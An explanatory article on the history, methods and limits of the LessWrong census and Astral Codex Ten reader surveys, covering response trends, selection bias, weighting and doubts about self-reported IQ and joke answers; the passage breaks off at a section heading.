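# Surveys of the rationalist community: who its members are, what they believe and how they see AI risk

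## What are these surveys, and who has run them?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people interested in reasoning well and, in many cases, in the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It grew up around LessWrong, an online forum that opened in 2009 as an offshoot of the blog Overcoming Bias. The forum's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays on belief, evidence and decision-making that the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. The community now extends well beyond the forum to local meetups, podcasts, training workshops and other blogs.

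By far the best known of those blogs is by Scott Alexander, the pen name of an American psychiatrist who became known for his writing on LessWrong. He called it Slate Star Codex until 2020 and Astral Codex Ten, or ACX, from 2021. It covers topics including medicine, politics and AI, and a large share of its readers do not consider themselves rationalists.

The LessWrong census is a roughly annual questionnaire that volunteers write and run for the forum's users. The ACX survey is Alexander's questionnaire for his own readers, which he has run in most years since 2014. Both rely on self-selected respondents rather than random samples, because an organiser posts a link and anyone who sees it can choose to answer. Despite its name, no edition of the census has come close to counting everybody.

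The census's aims are also modest. The introduction to *The LessWrong Community Census*, the forum's collection of census posts, lists three. The first is to have data to learn from, argue over and practise on, the second is to know more about the users, and the third is to satisfy curiosity.

### From Alexander to Screwtape

Alexander started the census in the spring of 2009, a few weeks after the forum opened, and published answers from 166 people that May. He skipped 2010 and ran one every autumn from 2011 to 2014, with between 1,090 and 1,636 respondents each time. The dated posts in LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey threads, show a regular schedule from 2012, with a call for critiques and new questions in October or November, the survey two or three weeks later, and a long results post in December or January.

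In 2014 Alexander also surveyed the readers of his blog for the first time. He ran no LessWrong census in 2015, and by then the forum was visibly declining. Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser who later revived the census, describes this period in *2022 Survey Results* (2023). Many early users had moved to Alexander's blog, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr, where they still talked mostly to one another. The 2016 census was meant to reach them. A user called Elo opened it on 30 March as a survey of the rationalist "diaspora", and people reposted the link on the sites where these users had gone. In all, 3,083 people answered, which is still the record. Another user, namespace, published the results in May, along with the first part of a four-part analysis that ran until September.

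After that, the surveys became irregular. Namespace collected questions in April 2017 but did not open the survey until September, and only about 300 people took it. In October namespace wrote a follow-up post titled "HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family". No survey ran in 2018 or 2019. In June 2020 a user called B Jacobs ran a short demographic survey and got 61 responses.

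The revival began with the "2022" census, which ran mostly in February 2023. Screwtape asked for comments on a draft on 25 January 2023 and opened the form five days later. He had just taken over coordinating ACX meetups around the world and wanted to know, among other things, how people who go to meetups differ from those who don't. He posted the link only on LessWrong because he wanted responses from the forum's users, not rationalists from Twitter or Tumblr. The census received 186 responses in 28 days, 172 of them in the first week. Of the 176 people who said whether they had taken an earlier census, 131 had not.

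Screwtape changed tactics for the next edition. He had the survey advertised in one place after another and counted the new responses in the day or two after each notice (Screwtape, 2024, *2023 Survey Results*). He received 558 responses in 32 days. In December 2024 he had less time for publicity but still hoped for more than a thousand responses, and he got 279 in 33 days.

By 2017, the ACX survey had drawn more respondents than any of the forum's surveys. The number peaked at 8,171 in 2019 and has since fallen by a little over a quarter. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports 5,981 respondents, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975.

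| Year in the survey's name | Organiser of the LessWrong census | LessWrong responses | ACX responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | 166 | – |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1,090 | – |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | 1,195 | – |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | 1,636 | – |
| 2014 | Scott Alexander | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | Elo and namespace | 3,083 | – |
| 2017 | namespace | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | – | – | 8,077 |
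| 2019 | – | – | 8,171 |
| 2020 | B Jacobs | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | Screwtape | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | Screwtape | 558 | – |
| 2024 | Screwtape | 279 | 5,981 |
| 2025 | Screwtape | no results by June 2026 | 5,975 |

Alexander collected the answers to his 2025 survey in late December 2024 and early January 2025, so it is best compared with the 2024 census, not the 2025 one. The blog's survey drew about 21 times as many people as the forum's 2024 census.

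Screwtape's main theory is that the census shrank so much because people stopped expecting it once it stopped being annual. He also suspects that the organiser's fame affects turnout. He measured fame by karma, the forum's running total of votes on a user's posts and comments, and put Elo at about an eighth of Alexander's total and himself at about a fortieth. But he points out that fame can't fully explain turnout, because Elo's survey drew twice as many people as Alexander's last one.

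Publicity looks like the stronger factor. The 2023 and 2024 editions had the same organiser, opened on the same day of the year and stayed open for about the same time. The obvious differences were the amount of advertising and the length of the questionnaire, which Screwtape had cut by a third. The shorter questionnaire should have helped, but the count fell by exactly half. Alexander can reach people more easily because every subscriber to his blog gets the survey by email, while LessWrong users have to come across a post. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether the forum is growing or shrinking, though they matter a good deal for whom the answers can represent.

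### How a census is made

The current editions are called "unofficial" because Screwtape does not work for LessWrong. He is a volunteer, although Lightcone, the organisation behind the site, has paid him for work on events. The site's staff and related groups, such as the rationality-training group Guild of the Rose and the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, each send him a handful of questions for the survey.

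A census begins with a public draft. For the 2025 edition, Screwtape posted one at the start of November, marked it as not yet open, and took suggestions for about a month. Much of the questionnaire carries over from year to year, often in Alexander's original wording, which makes it possible to compare results over time. Other questions change with each edition, including a trivia question for which respondents give a number and then the probability that their answer is within 10% of the truth.

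The recurring complaint about these surveys is their length. The 2023 questionnaire had about 150 questions and the 2024 one about 100. For 2025, Screwtape planned 95 questions in sixteen sections, the largest being probabilities (15) and sex and gender (10). A more experienced survey-maker then advised him to ask at most 70. He said in the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) that he had failed to get down to that number. The questions he cut included the previous year's on the use of AI chatbots, and a reader asked almost at once where they had gone.

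Public review doesn't catch every mistake. The 2025 trivia question asked for a date, and a commenter objected that a 10% margin makes no sense for a calendar year. For the American Declaration of Independence, any answer from about 1600 to 1950 would be within the margin. Screwtape agreed that "within 50 years" would have been better, but people were already filling in the form.

The census is a Google Form, open for about a month. By tradition, respondents leave a comment afterwards saying that they took it, and other users reward them with karma. The quickest and most general questions come first, and respondents can stop at any point and submit what they have, so the number of answers varies widely from one question to the next. Of the 279 people who took part in 2024, 274 gave their age, 160 said how much they had donated to charity and 66 reported an IQ score.

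Screwtape opened the 2025 census on 7 December 2025 and planned to close it on 8 January 2026. It has since closed. He intended to publish an analysis in late January, but in June 2026 LessWrong's index still listed only the request for comments and the survey, not the results. The most recent census with published results is therefore the 2024 one, which he wrote up in March 2025.

The blog's survey was also late in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026), a list of the year's posts, shows no reader survey up to mid-April, and Alexander posted the questionnaire later that year.

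### What the organisers publish

After each survey, the organiser publishes a results post and a file of individual answers that anyone can download. Respondents choose whether their answers go into the file. On the LessWrong census they can agree to be counted in the summary figures but left out of the public data, and around a third chose that in 2022. Screwtape warns that results recalculated from the public file are likely to differ somewhat from the published ones. A much smaller share of ACX respondents withhold their answers. In 2025, about 5,500 of the 5,975 respondents let Alexander share theirs.

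Both organisers also strip out details that could identify someone. From the 2022 census file Screwtape removed:

- the time at which each person submitted the form;
- the key that respondents could use to find their own row;
- several written answers, including favourite books and closing comments.

When three or fewer people shared a country, a religious denomination or another category that could identify them, he usually merged them into a broader group or into "Other".

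Alexander, whose questionnaire is much larger and more personal, goes further. In 2025 he deleted email addresses, some long written answers, some questions about sex and some political questions that people might get into trouble for answering honestly. He rounded ages to the nearest ten years, dropped the detailed ethnicity question, recorded every income above $1 million as $1 million, and removed the names of countries with fewer than ten respondents. Researchers who need the fuller data can write to him and explain why.

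Because of these edits, some questions can't be answered from the public ACX file. For example, it gives ages in ten-year steps, so it can't show whether the readership aged by one year between two surveys. The overall percentages on the blog's results page don't have this problem. That page covers all respondents, because Google Forms gives Alexander no way to restrict it to people who agreed to share their answers. He removes the written answers from it instead.

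### How to read the figures

For questions with fixed options, the results posts give the number and percentage of people who chose each option. The percentages are based on those who answered that question, not everyone who opened the survey.

Screwtape summarizes numerical answers in a single line. For example, the ages in the 2024 census appear as "32 + 10.1 (25, 31, 37) [n=274]". The first figure is the mean, or average. The second is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean (the plus sign does not indicate addition). The last is the number of people who answered.

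The three figures in round brackets are the quartiles. If the 274 ages are listed from lowest to highest, the one a quarter of the way along is 25, the middle one (the median) is 31 and the one three quarters of the way along is 37. About half of the respondents are between 25 and 37.

The mean and median are close for age, which has a natural upper limit, but far apart for charitable giving. In the same census, Screwtape asked people how many dollars they had given to charity in the past year. The 160 people who answered had given a mean of $7,085 and a median of $300, with a first quartile of zero and a third quartile of $5,000.

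Both averages are correct, and the gap comes from a few very large gifts. A mean across 160 respondents implies total donations of about $1.13 million. Seven people reported giving more than $30,000 each. Based on the published brackets and the median, the other 153 can have given at most about $644,000, so the seven gave at least $490,000, or more than two fifths of the money. Without them, the mean could be no higher than about $4,200, while the median would stay at $300 or fall slightly. The mean is the figure to use for the group's total giving, but the median is a much better guide to what a typical respondent gave.

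An answer in the wrong units can distort a mean as much as a single fortune can. In the 2022 census, Screwtape asked for the population of Canada in 1970, in millions, but some of the 155 people who answered typed out the full number. The mean answer was 3,529,249 million. When he divided the oversized answers by a million, the mean fell to 32 million, while the median moved only from 24 million to 20.5 million. The true figure is 21 million.

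## Whom do the surveys reach, and whom do they miss?

The 2024 census had 279 respondents. Using the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but no way of summarising the data can include the views of people who didn't respond. How well the answers represent a larger group depends on which group the reader has in mind and on how the respondents differ from the rest of it.

### Which groups each survey can describe

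"LessWrong people" can mean anyone who reads the site, people with accounts, people who write there, people who call themselves rationalists, or people who work on AI safety. The table shows how many respondents to the 2024 census belonged to each group, or to the closest group the questions could identify.

| Group | Respondents in the 2024 census | Other surveys that reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Readers without an account | 45 | – |
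| Account holders | 228 | – |
| Authors of at least one post | 111 | – |
| People who count themselves part of the LessWrong community | 120 "yes", 112 "sorta" | ACX survey of 2025: 700 "yes", 2,396 "sorta" |
| People who count themselves part of the AI alignment community | 62 "yes", 75 "sorta" | Surveys of alignment researchers |

Readers without an account are probably the largest group, and the census covers them least well. Nobody checks that respondents use LessWrong, and Screwtape admitted in *2022 Survey Results* that he had no way to prove they did. In 2024, 27 of the 247 people who estimated their average daily time on the site answered zero minutes, although some of them may visit once a week and round down.

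The surveys reach people who write on the site much better than people who only read it. Two thirds of the respondents who described their use of the site in 2024 had posted at least a comment.

For people who call themselves rationalists, the blog's survey is the larger source. In 2025, 700 people answered yes to its question "Do you identify as a Less Wronger or 'rationalist'?", nearly six times the 120 who gave the equivalent answer on the forum's census. However, all 700 read the same blog. Screwtape also suspects that parts of the community now descend from LessWrong without referring to it. People there may think much as rationalists do without using the word or seeing either survey.

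Neither survey is a good guide to people who work on AI safety. A person can feel part of the alignment community without working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Only 41 respondents to the 2024 census worked or studied in AI of any kind. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed alignment researchers directly and got about 125 responses, which they report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

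Even specialised surveys can reach different findings because they sample different people. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers people who spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause within effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Its findings on longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight, differed from those of a broader survey, and it attributes most of the difference to the samples. The broader survey included hundreds of people who were still choosing a career or who earned money to give away.

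*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* surveyed people attending an event, and a reader objected to presenting their answers as what the field's leaders agree on. In July 2026, *Community polls on alignment controversies II* put the same questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and to anyone on the forum who wanted to answer. Its organisers plan to publish the two sets of answers together for comparison.

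### How far the two audiences overlap

In the public data from the 2025 ACX survey, 12.7% of the 5,493 people who answered the question called themselves rationalists, 43.6% said "sorta" and 43.6% said no. The 2022 figures were much the same, at 13.8%, 41.9% and 44.3%.

In its 2024 census, the forum asked the reverse question. Of 263 respondents, 33.1% considered themselves members of the Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten community, 38.0% said "sorta" and 28.9% said no. Forum users are therefore more likely to identify with the blog than the blog's readers are to identify with the forum.

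The size of the overlap depends on whether "sorta" counts as a yes. If it does, 56% of the blog's respondents are rationalists; otherwise, about one in eight are. In his 2024 results post, Screwtape put the overlap at about two thirds in one place and at maybe half in another.

The overlap also limits how far one survey can confirm the other, since part of any agreement comes from the same people answering both. In the 2022 census, 88 of the 184 people who answered said they had also taken that year's ACX survey. They made up nearly half of the census's respondents but only about 1% of the ACX survey's.

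### Who answers the census

In the 2024 census, 27% of respondents said that at least one of their LessWrong posts had reached the front page. Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of users in general and called the figure an obvious selection effect. He is surely right, since reading the site takes far less effort than writing a post that reaches the front page.

Meetups show a similar pattern. In 2024, 94 respondents had attended a LessWrong meetup and 33 had organised one, or about one organiser for every three attendees. This is probably because organisers are more willing to fill in a census, although some groups do take turns organising. Screwtape also suspected that organisers were more willing to respond when he saw a lopsided ratio in the 2022 results.

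The share of census respondents who had taken it before also rose, from 25% in 2022 to 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The last increase is little evidence of loyalty, because the number of repeat takers fell from 166 to 140 between 2023 and 2024. The number of people who said they were new to the census fell much further, from 349 to 119. Newcomers therefore account for nearly all of the drop in turnout, and they depend most on publicity to hear about a survey.

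Screwtape's 2023 advertising test gives some idea of which publicity works. Only two of that December's announcements produced a rise in responses that he could distinguish from ordinary variation. Two podcasts, *The Bayesian Conspiracy* and *The Mindkiller*, mentioned the census around 11 December, and LessWrong put a banner on its front page on 28 December. The one-day rise after the podcasts was almost twice the banner's, but the banner's effect lasted longer, and the podcasts and the banner brought in roughly the same number of people overall.

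The test was not a fair comparison, because by late December many people who would have responded to the banner had already taken the census, and some of them may have heard about it from the podcasts. Respondents' own accounts also suggest the opposite of what the test found. Of the 544 people who said where they had found the link, 413 named LessWrong, 91 named the chat service Discord and only 16 named *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. But a listener who heard about the census on a podcast and then went to LessWrong to find it could truthfully have named LessWrong, so the test and the respondents' accounts can both be right.

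A single podcast could noticeably change who was in the sample. In 2024, 14% of respondents counted themselves part of the community around the *Bayesian Conspiracy* podcast. Screwtape suspects that the podcast and the Guild of the Rose are well represented partly because they encourage their followers to take part.

The blog's survey has a different bias. Alexander emails it to all his subscribers, so it can reach people who would never write a comment. In the 2025 results on Astral Codex Ten, he noticed that 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, while the comments under his posts on crime seemed to him to call almost unanimously for harsher punishment. That is his impression of the comments, not a count, but it is a useful reason not to judge a readership by the people who write the most.

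### How large the error can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how far the average of any sample, random or not, lies from the average of the population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds. The trait's standard deviation in the population is σ, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no trait that a share p of people have. The correlation between having the trait and responding, across the whole population, is ρ. It is positive if people with the trait are more likely to respond than people without it, negative if they are less likely, and zero if both groups are equally likely.

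To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people in the population who respond and 0 for the rest, and let G be 1 for people with the trait and 0 for the rest. The share with the trait among respondents is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle term of the formula.

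Nothing in this is an approximation. The formula holds for every sample, provided that people answer truthfully.

Suppose that LessWrong has 20,000 users (an assumed figure), that 279 of them respond, and that 26% of all users have some trait. The responding share f is then 0.014, the middle term is 8.4, and σ is 0.44. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 8.4 × 0.44, or about 18 percentage points, so the census would show 44% instead of 26%. The textbook standard error for a random sample of 279 people is only 2.6 points.

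If the census shows 26%, the true share is about 12% when ρ is 0.05 and about 47% when ρ is −0.05.

When so few people respond, even a correlation of 0.05 between having a trait and responding means a large difference in response rates. In the first example, 2.4% of people with the trait answer the census and 1.0% of the others do, so people with the trait are 2.3 times as likely to respond. The correlation could easily be higher for traits that go with enthusiasm for the forum. If 5% of the 20,000 users had written a front-page post, compared with 27% of census respondents, the correlation would be about 0.12.

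The assumed number of users has little effect on the error. With 80,000 users and the same ratio of 2.3, the correlation would be about 0.025 and the error would still be 18 points. The error comes from one group being more willing to respond than another, and nobody has measured the size of that difference for either survey.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ very close to zero. Meng shows that its typical size is then about one divided by the square root of the population size, or 0.007 for 20,000 people. With that value, the formula gives the textbook error of 2.6 points. In the example with a correlation of 0.05, the 279 answers are about as accurate as answers from six people picked at random.

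In his own example, he used a large survey from the 2016 American presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

The same reasoning applies to the ACX survey, where a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from who chooses to respond. With the survey's 5,975 respondents in 2025, the standard error on a figure of 26% would be about 0.6 points. But if readers with the trait were 2.3 times as likely to respond as those without it, the result would still be 18 points off.

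### Comparing one year with another

Selection distorts trends less if it stays the same from year to year, because similar errors largely cancel out when one year's figure is subtracted from another's. But selection into the census has changed. Suppose that 40% of repeat takers and 20% of everyone else hold some opinion, and that nobody changes their mind. The census would put the opinion at 26% if repeat takers made up 31% of the sample, and at 30% if they made up 52%. That would look like a four-point rise in a single year, but it would be entirely due to a change in who took the census.

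The median respondent was 29 in 2023 and 31 in 2024. The same people would have aged only one year, so at least part of the change came from a different mix of respondents.

The gap between 2016 and 2022 is a much bigger problem. The forum had only two small surveys in those years, and the censuses on either side recruited differently. The 2016 organisers looked for rationalists all over the internet, while Screwtape limited the 2022 census to LessWrong. Between the two censuses, the site also changed how it sorted posts, and ChatGPT came out shortly before the 2022 census opened.

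Only 45 respondents to the 2022 census said they had taken an earlier one, so a comparison with 2016 is mostly between different people. When Screwtape charted the results over time, the share who had read most of the Sequences was about ten percentage points higher in 2022 than in 2016. He guessed that this was a selection effect, because a census that fewer people came across would attract the most devoted users. Respondents also now give much earlier dates for the Singularity, when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass our own. Opinion may well have shifted as AI improved, but the census results can't be used to separate that from the change in respondents.

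The ACX survey, which ran in most of those years, fills part of the gap. It can show how the blog's readers changed, but not whether forum users changed in the same way.

Following the same people from one survey to the next would settle many of these questions. The organisers of the separate survey of effective altruists can do this for respondents who log in or give an email address. The share of respondents on the political left fell between 2022 and 2024, and changed views explain this better than departures do, though some readers had assumed that left-wing members had quit. Of the 228 people who placed themselves on the left in 2022 and answered the politics question again in 2024, 61 had moved to the centre-left. People on the left also disappeared from the survey at about the same rate as people in the centre (77% against 74%).

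The published census results don't link individual respondents' answers from one year to the next. But they show whether each respondent has taken the census before, so an analyst could at least examine repeat takers and newcomers separately.

### What the answers are still good for

People who defend these surveys often point out that there is nothing better. A random sample needs a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone in the population. Nobody has such a list of rationalists, and nobody could make one, because membership depends largely on whether people see themselves as rationalists.

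That argument is weaker for narrower groups. LessWrong has a list of its account holders, and Alexander has one of his email subscribers. Either could invite a few hundred people at random, remind them several times and perhaps pay them. Some would still refuse, but the organiser would know what share had done so. The argument does hold for readers without accounts and for the wider community.

Results that stay the same from year to year rule out some explanations. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 censuses received different amounts of advertising, yet the median probability respondents gave to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was 50% each time. That figure is unlikely to result from where Screwtape happened to post the link. But a bias can also persist from year to year. The share of respondents with a front-page post was 27%, 24% and 27% in the same three years, and Screwtape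 doesn't believe that figure holds for users in general.

In *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life, Not An Excuse For Rejecting Internet Surveys*, Alexander objects to people who dismiss an internet survey for its selection bias as though other studies had none. He thinks a critic should suggest how selection could have produced a particular result, test that explanation where possible, and accept that some explanations can never be tested.

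The size of the problem therefore depends on the question. When Alexander reported his readers' preference for older architecture, he acknowledged that they were a selected group but thought they were selected mostly for things other than taste in buildings. In Meng's terms, he assumed that ρ was close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for architecture but much less so for anything that draws people to a rationalist website, such as an interest in AI risk.

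The most useful defence is that relations between answers can be accurate even when the percentages are wrong. Suppose that being a programmer doubles a person's chance of responding and being a vegetarian triples it, so that vegetarian programmers are six times as likely to respond as people who are neither. The census will contain too many programmers and vegetarians, but the odds ratio, which compares the odds of being a vegetarian among programmers with the odds among everyone else, will be the same in the census as in the population.

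The condition is that each trait multiplies the chance of responding by the same amount whether or not a person has the other. When that fails, selection can create a relation out of nothing. Take 20,000 users again and suppose that 20% go to meetups and 20% write posts, with no connection between the two. If 3% of the people who do either or both respond, but only 0.5% of those who do neither, the sample looks like this:

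| | Goes to meetups | Doesn't go to meetups |
|---|---|---|
| Writes posts | 24 | 96 |
| Doesn't write posts | 96 | 64 |

In this invented population, writing posts has no effect on whether people go to meetups. But among the 280 respondents, only 20% of those who write posts go to meetups, compared with 60% of those who don't, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that writing posts keeps people away. Correlations are therefore least reliable between two traits that each make people keen to answer the census, and safer between traits that have little to do with the forum.

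### What weighting could repair

Polling firms usually adjust an unbalanced sample by weighting it. They give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones, so that the sample matches the population on traits whose true figures they know.

LessWrong could partly correct for who answers its census by comparing responses about accounts, posts and karma with its own records, then weighting the results. If the records showed that 5% of users had written a front-page post, each 2024 respondent who had written one would get a weight of about 0.2, and everyone else 1.3. If 40% of the front-page authors and 21% of the other respondents held some opinion, weighting would lower the overall figure from 26% to 22%.

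For most other traits, there is no benchmark to weight the survey results to. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the survey of effective altruists, warns in its *Methodology* that selection bias is hard or impossible to correct without one. Its examples of benchmarks are an election result, a national census and a survey with a reward so generous that nearly everyone takes part. No benchmark exists for how many rationalists there are, how old they are or what they believe.

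Weighting by national demographics wouldn't help either, because the community was never a cross-section of any country. Even a sample with the right demographics can mislead. *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains this with Meng's election example. In it, a hypothetical sample of 2.3 million people matches American voters in every demographic respect, but Trump's supporters are very slightly less likely to answer. Weighting by age, sex or race would change nothing, because those proportions are already correct.

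If LessWrong users who are more worried about AI are more likely to take the census than others who match them on age, profession and number of posts, weighting by those three traits won't correct the error. Weighting also can't account for people who had no chance of responding, including those who left the community years ago.

Weighting would also make the results depend heavily on a few respondents. If most of the site's readers had no account, most of the weight would go to the 45 such readers who answered in 2024. Even if those 45 were a random sample of readers without accounts, a figure of 26% among them would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

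## Can the individual answers be believed?

Weighting can correct for who responds, but not for wrong answers. People filling in a census can exaggerate, misremember, joke or misread a question, and the organiser usually can't check what they say. The longest argument about the accuracy of answers has been over IQ.

### The dispute over IQ

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and only about one person in 200 scores 138 or more. LessWrong respondents report scores close to that on average:

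| Census | Mean IQ reported | Median | People who gave an IQ | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 146 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 140 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 138.7 | 138 | 382 | 32% |
| 2014 | 138 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 136.8 | 139 | 46 | 25% |
| 2023 | 135.4 | 135 | 137 | 25% |
| 2024 | 137.4 | 135 | 66 | 24% |

Alexander recalled in *2011 Survey Results* that many people had ridiculed the 2009 IQ figure, and he joked that the forum had since been dumbed down. After the 2012 census, one user calculated that LessWrong's average IQ was falling by about two points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 115 by 2024. Most of the early fall came between 2009 and 2011, when the number of respondents grew more than sixfold, so it was more likely caused by a change in who answered.

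The 2022 answers have a standard deviation of 24.3, about twice the usual figure, and a mean below the median. One person entering zero would be enough to explain both.

Critics of the averages point first to the missing answers. In 2024, 213 of the 279 respondents gave no IQ. Many of them have probably never taken a test, but people are also likely to be more willing to report an impressive score than an ordinary one. If the 213 had an average IQ of 120, the average for the whole sample would be 124, not 137.

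The test scores themselves may also be misleading. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of those who gave their age at testing had been under 12. Schools and parents often have a child tested who seems unusually bright, and children with very high scores tend to score somewhat lower later, since luck plays a part in any extreme result. Other respondents may have relied on a free online test that inflates everyone's score.

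People may also exaggerate. The highest IQ anyone claimed in 2011 was 204, while Marilyn vos Savant, who held the Guinness record, had a score of 185. One defender of the figures argued that people who only read the forum have no reason to lie because they have no reputation there to protect. This only partly answers the concern, since people can flatter themselves anonymously too.

### Alexander's checks

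In 2012 Alexander collected other evidence. He asked for scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admission tests, and invited people to take an online IQ test at iqtest.dk. He then converted everything to the IQ scale in *2012 Survey Results*:

| Measure | Mean score | Answers | IQ equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported IQ | 138.7 | 382 | 139 |
| SAT, out of 1600 | 1485.8 | 321 | 144 |
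| ACT, out of 36 | 32.7 | 207 | 143 |
| iqtest.dk | 125.6 | 378 | 126 |

Reported IQ correlated with SAT scores (significant at the 1% level) and with scores on the online test iqtest.dk (at the 5% level), but SAT and iqtest.dk scores did not correlate with each other. Alexander trusted iqtest.dk least, partly because many respondents had complained that it behaved strangely. But he argued that even iqtest.dk put the average IQ at 125 to 130, so the true average was probably in the 130s and self-reports were more accurate than people thought.

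Other users objected to how Alexander converted SAT scores to IQ. His conversion table predated the mid-1990s, when the test's publisher rescaled the SAT and made very high scores more common. With newer figures, an average of 1486 corresponded to about the 97th percentile, or an IQ of 128. The old table would still be right for people who took the old test, but there can't have been many of them. Three quarters of the 2012 respondents were 31 or younger, so they would have reached the usual age for the SAT in about 1998 or later.

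Alexander himself later doubted the figures. In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, he compared the 2014 census with a 2023 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning. The LessWrong respondents reported an average IQ of 138 and an average SAT score of 1446, which he converted to an IQ of 140. In the Clearer Thinking survey, the averages were 130 and 1350, and the SAT score converted to an IQ of 134. The two measures agreed just as well there, even though the respondents were paid online workers, whose IQs should have been about average.

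This badly weakens the 2012 argument, because the SAT check would have confirmed a figure that was almost certainly wrong. When Clearer Thinking estimated participants' IQs itself, those recruited through a paid platform averaged 100 and those from social media averaged 121, both well below 130.

Part of the problem was that the website Alexander used for the conversion matched percentiles directly, so someone in the top 1% on the SAT got the IQ of someone in the top 1% on an IQ test. That would be correct only if both tests ranked people in exactly the same order. Because they don't, people with an extreme score on one test are, on average, less extreme on the other. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the tests, the expected IQ is 100 plus 0.8 times the matched score's distance from 100. A matched score of 144 then becomes about 135, and 128 becomes about 122. SAT takers are above average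 to begin with, which pushes the estimate back up a little.

Unreliable online tests explain less of the high reported IQs than critics supposed. About 150 LessWrong respondents said their score came from a respected test, such as the Wechsler scales or the Stanford-Binet, or from a session run by Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Their average was 140, slightly above everyone else's. But selective answering could also produce this high average, since someone who took Mensa's test and didn't qualify has little reason to mention it.

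Selective answering is a smaller problem for SAT scores than the low number of answers suggests, because few people outside the United States take the test. In the 2024 census, 73 people gave a score out of 1600 and 34 gave one out of 2400, the scale in use from 2005 to 2016. If all of them were Americans and nobody gave both, they made up 79% of its 135 American respondents. The average on the 1600-point scale has also been fairly steady, at 1446 in 2014 and between 1486 and 1499 in 2012, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

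Respondents could be inflating their SAT scores too, but a group with ordinary results is unlikely to do so this consistently. The typical respondent is probably well above average, but the evidence for a mean IQ of 138 is much weaker. Among people who report a score, a true average in the 120s fits the newer conversions and the online test better. The average for the other three quarters of the sample may well be lower.

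### Lizard people, a hippopotamus and a flat Earth

Joke answers barely change a median, but they can make up most of the support for a rare belief. Alexander's essay *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013) gave the problem its usual name. It starts from an automated telephone poll in which 4% of Americans said shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and another 7% weren't sure.

Alexander doubted that many of the 4% meant it. Some had probably forgotten which button stood for yes, and some may have gone along with an official-sounding voice. Others were annoyed at being called during dinner, or thought it was funny. He suggested that pollsters add a claim nobody could believe, such as "Barack Obama is a hippopotamus", and subtract the share who agree from the results for other questions.

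In the same poll, 13% said that Obama was the Antichrist. Subtracting 4 percentage points for false answers leaves 9%, and Alexander thought that many of those people were expressing dislike of Obama rather than a belief about him. The subtraction is rough because it assumes that every question attracts the same number of false answers, and funnier questions may attract more.

A few false answers can also make two beliefs appear linked. Alexander's example was a study by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, who recruited people through climate blogs and reported that climate sceptics were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Critics who reanalysed the data found few sceptics in the sample. They traced most of the link to a few people, most of whom had given the most sceptical answer to every climate question and the most credulous answer to every conspiracy question.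 Alexander suspected that these people were opponents of the sceptics trying to make them look foolish, but he asked someone independent to check.

The same danger applies to any small group in the census. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys*, an overview on Gwern.net, warns that once an answer is rare enough, most or all of the people who give it may be joking, careless or confused. In a census of 279 people, 4% is 11 respondents. Only eight respondents in 2024 said that they had never used an AI chatbot or similar model directly, so an analyst should be very cautious about describing what such people think.

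Screwtape has set a trap of this kind in each of his censuses with published results, asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. In 2022 he asked about the lizard people. The highest of the 163 answers was 7%, with clusters at 5%, 1%, 0.1% and lower. He had planned to treat answers of 1% or more as suspicious and expected a clear gap between jokers and everyone else, but there wasn't one. The people he had flagged gave ordinary, varied answers to most other questions, although few of them were firm sceptics about religion or the supernatural. He came to doubt that they were just trolls, and in *2022 Survey Results* he wrote a fond open letter to one of them. A sincere person might answer 1% or 5% because they feel that no probability should be too close to zero.

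The trap question in 2023 was Alexander's, which asked for the probability that Obama is secretly a hippopotamus. Of 513 people, two answered about 100% and one answered 69.42%. Those three answers account for more than half of the mean, which was 0.9%, while the median was zero. In 2024 Screwtape asked for the probability that the Earth is flat. The highest of the 246 answers was 4.2%, and only four were above 1%.

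Blatant jokers are therefore much rarer in the census than in the telephone poll, at three in 513 in the worst year. This makes sense, because people choose to take the census, whereas the poll called them unprompted. The trap questions don't detect subtler falsehoods, though, since someone who adds ten points to an IQ score has no reason to say that the Earth is flat.

### Attention and honesty

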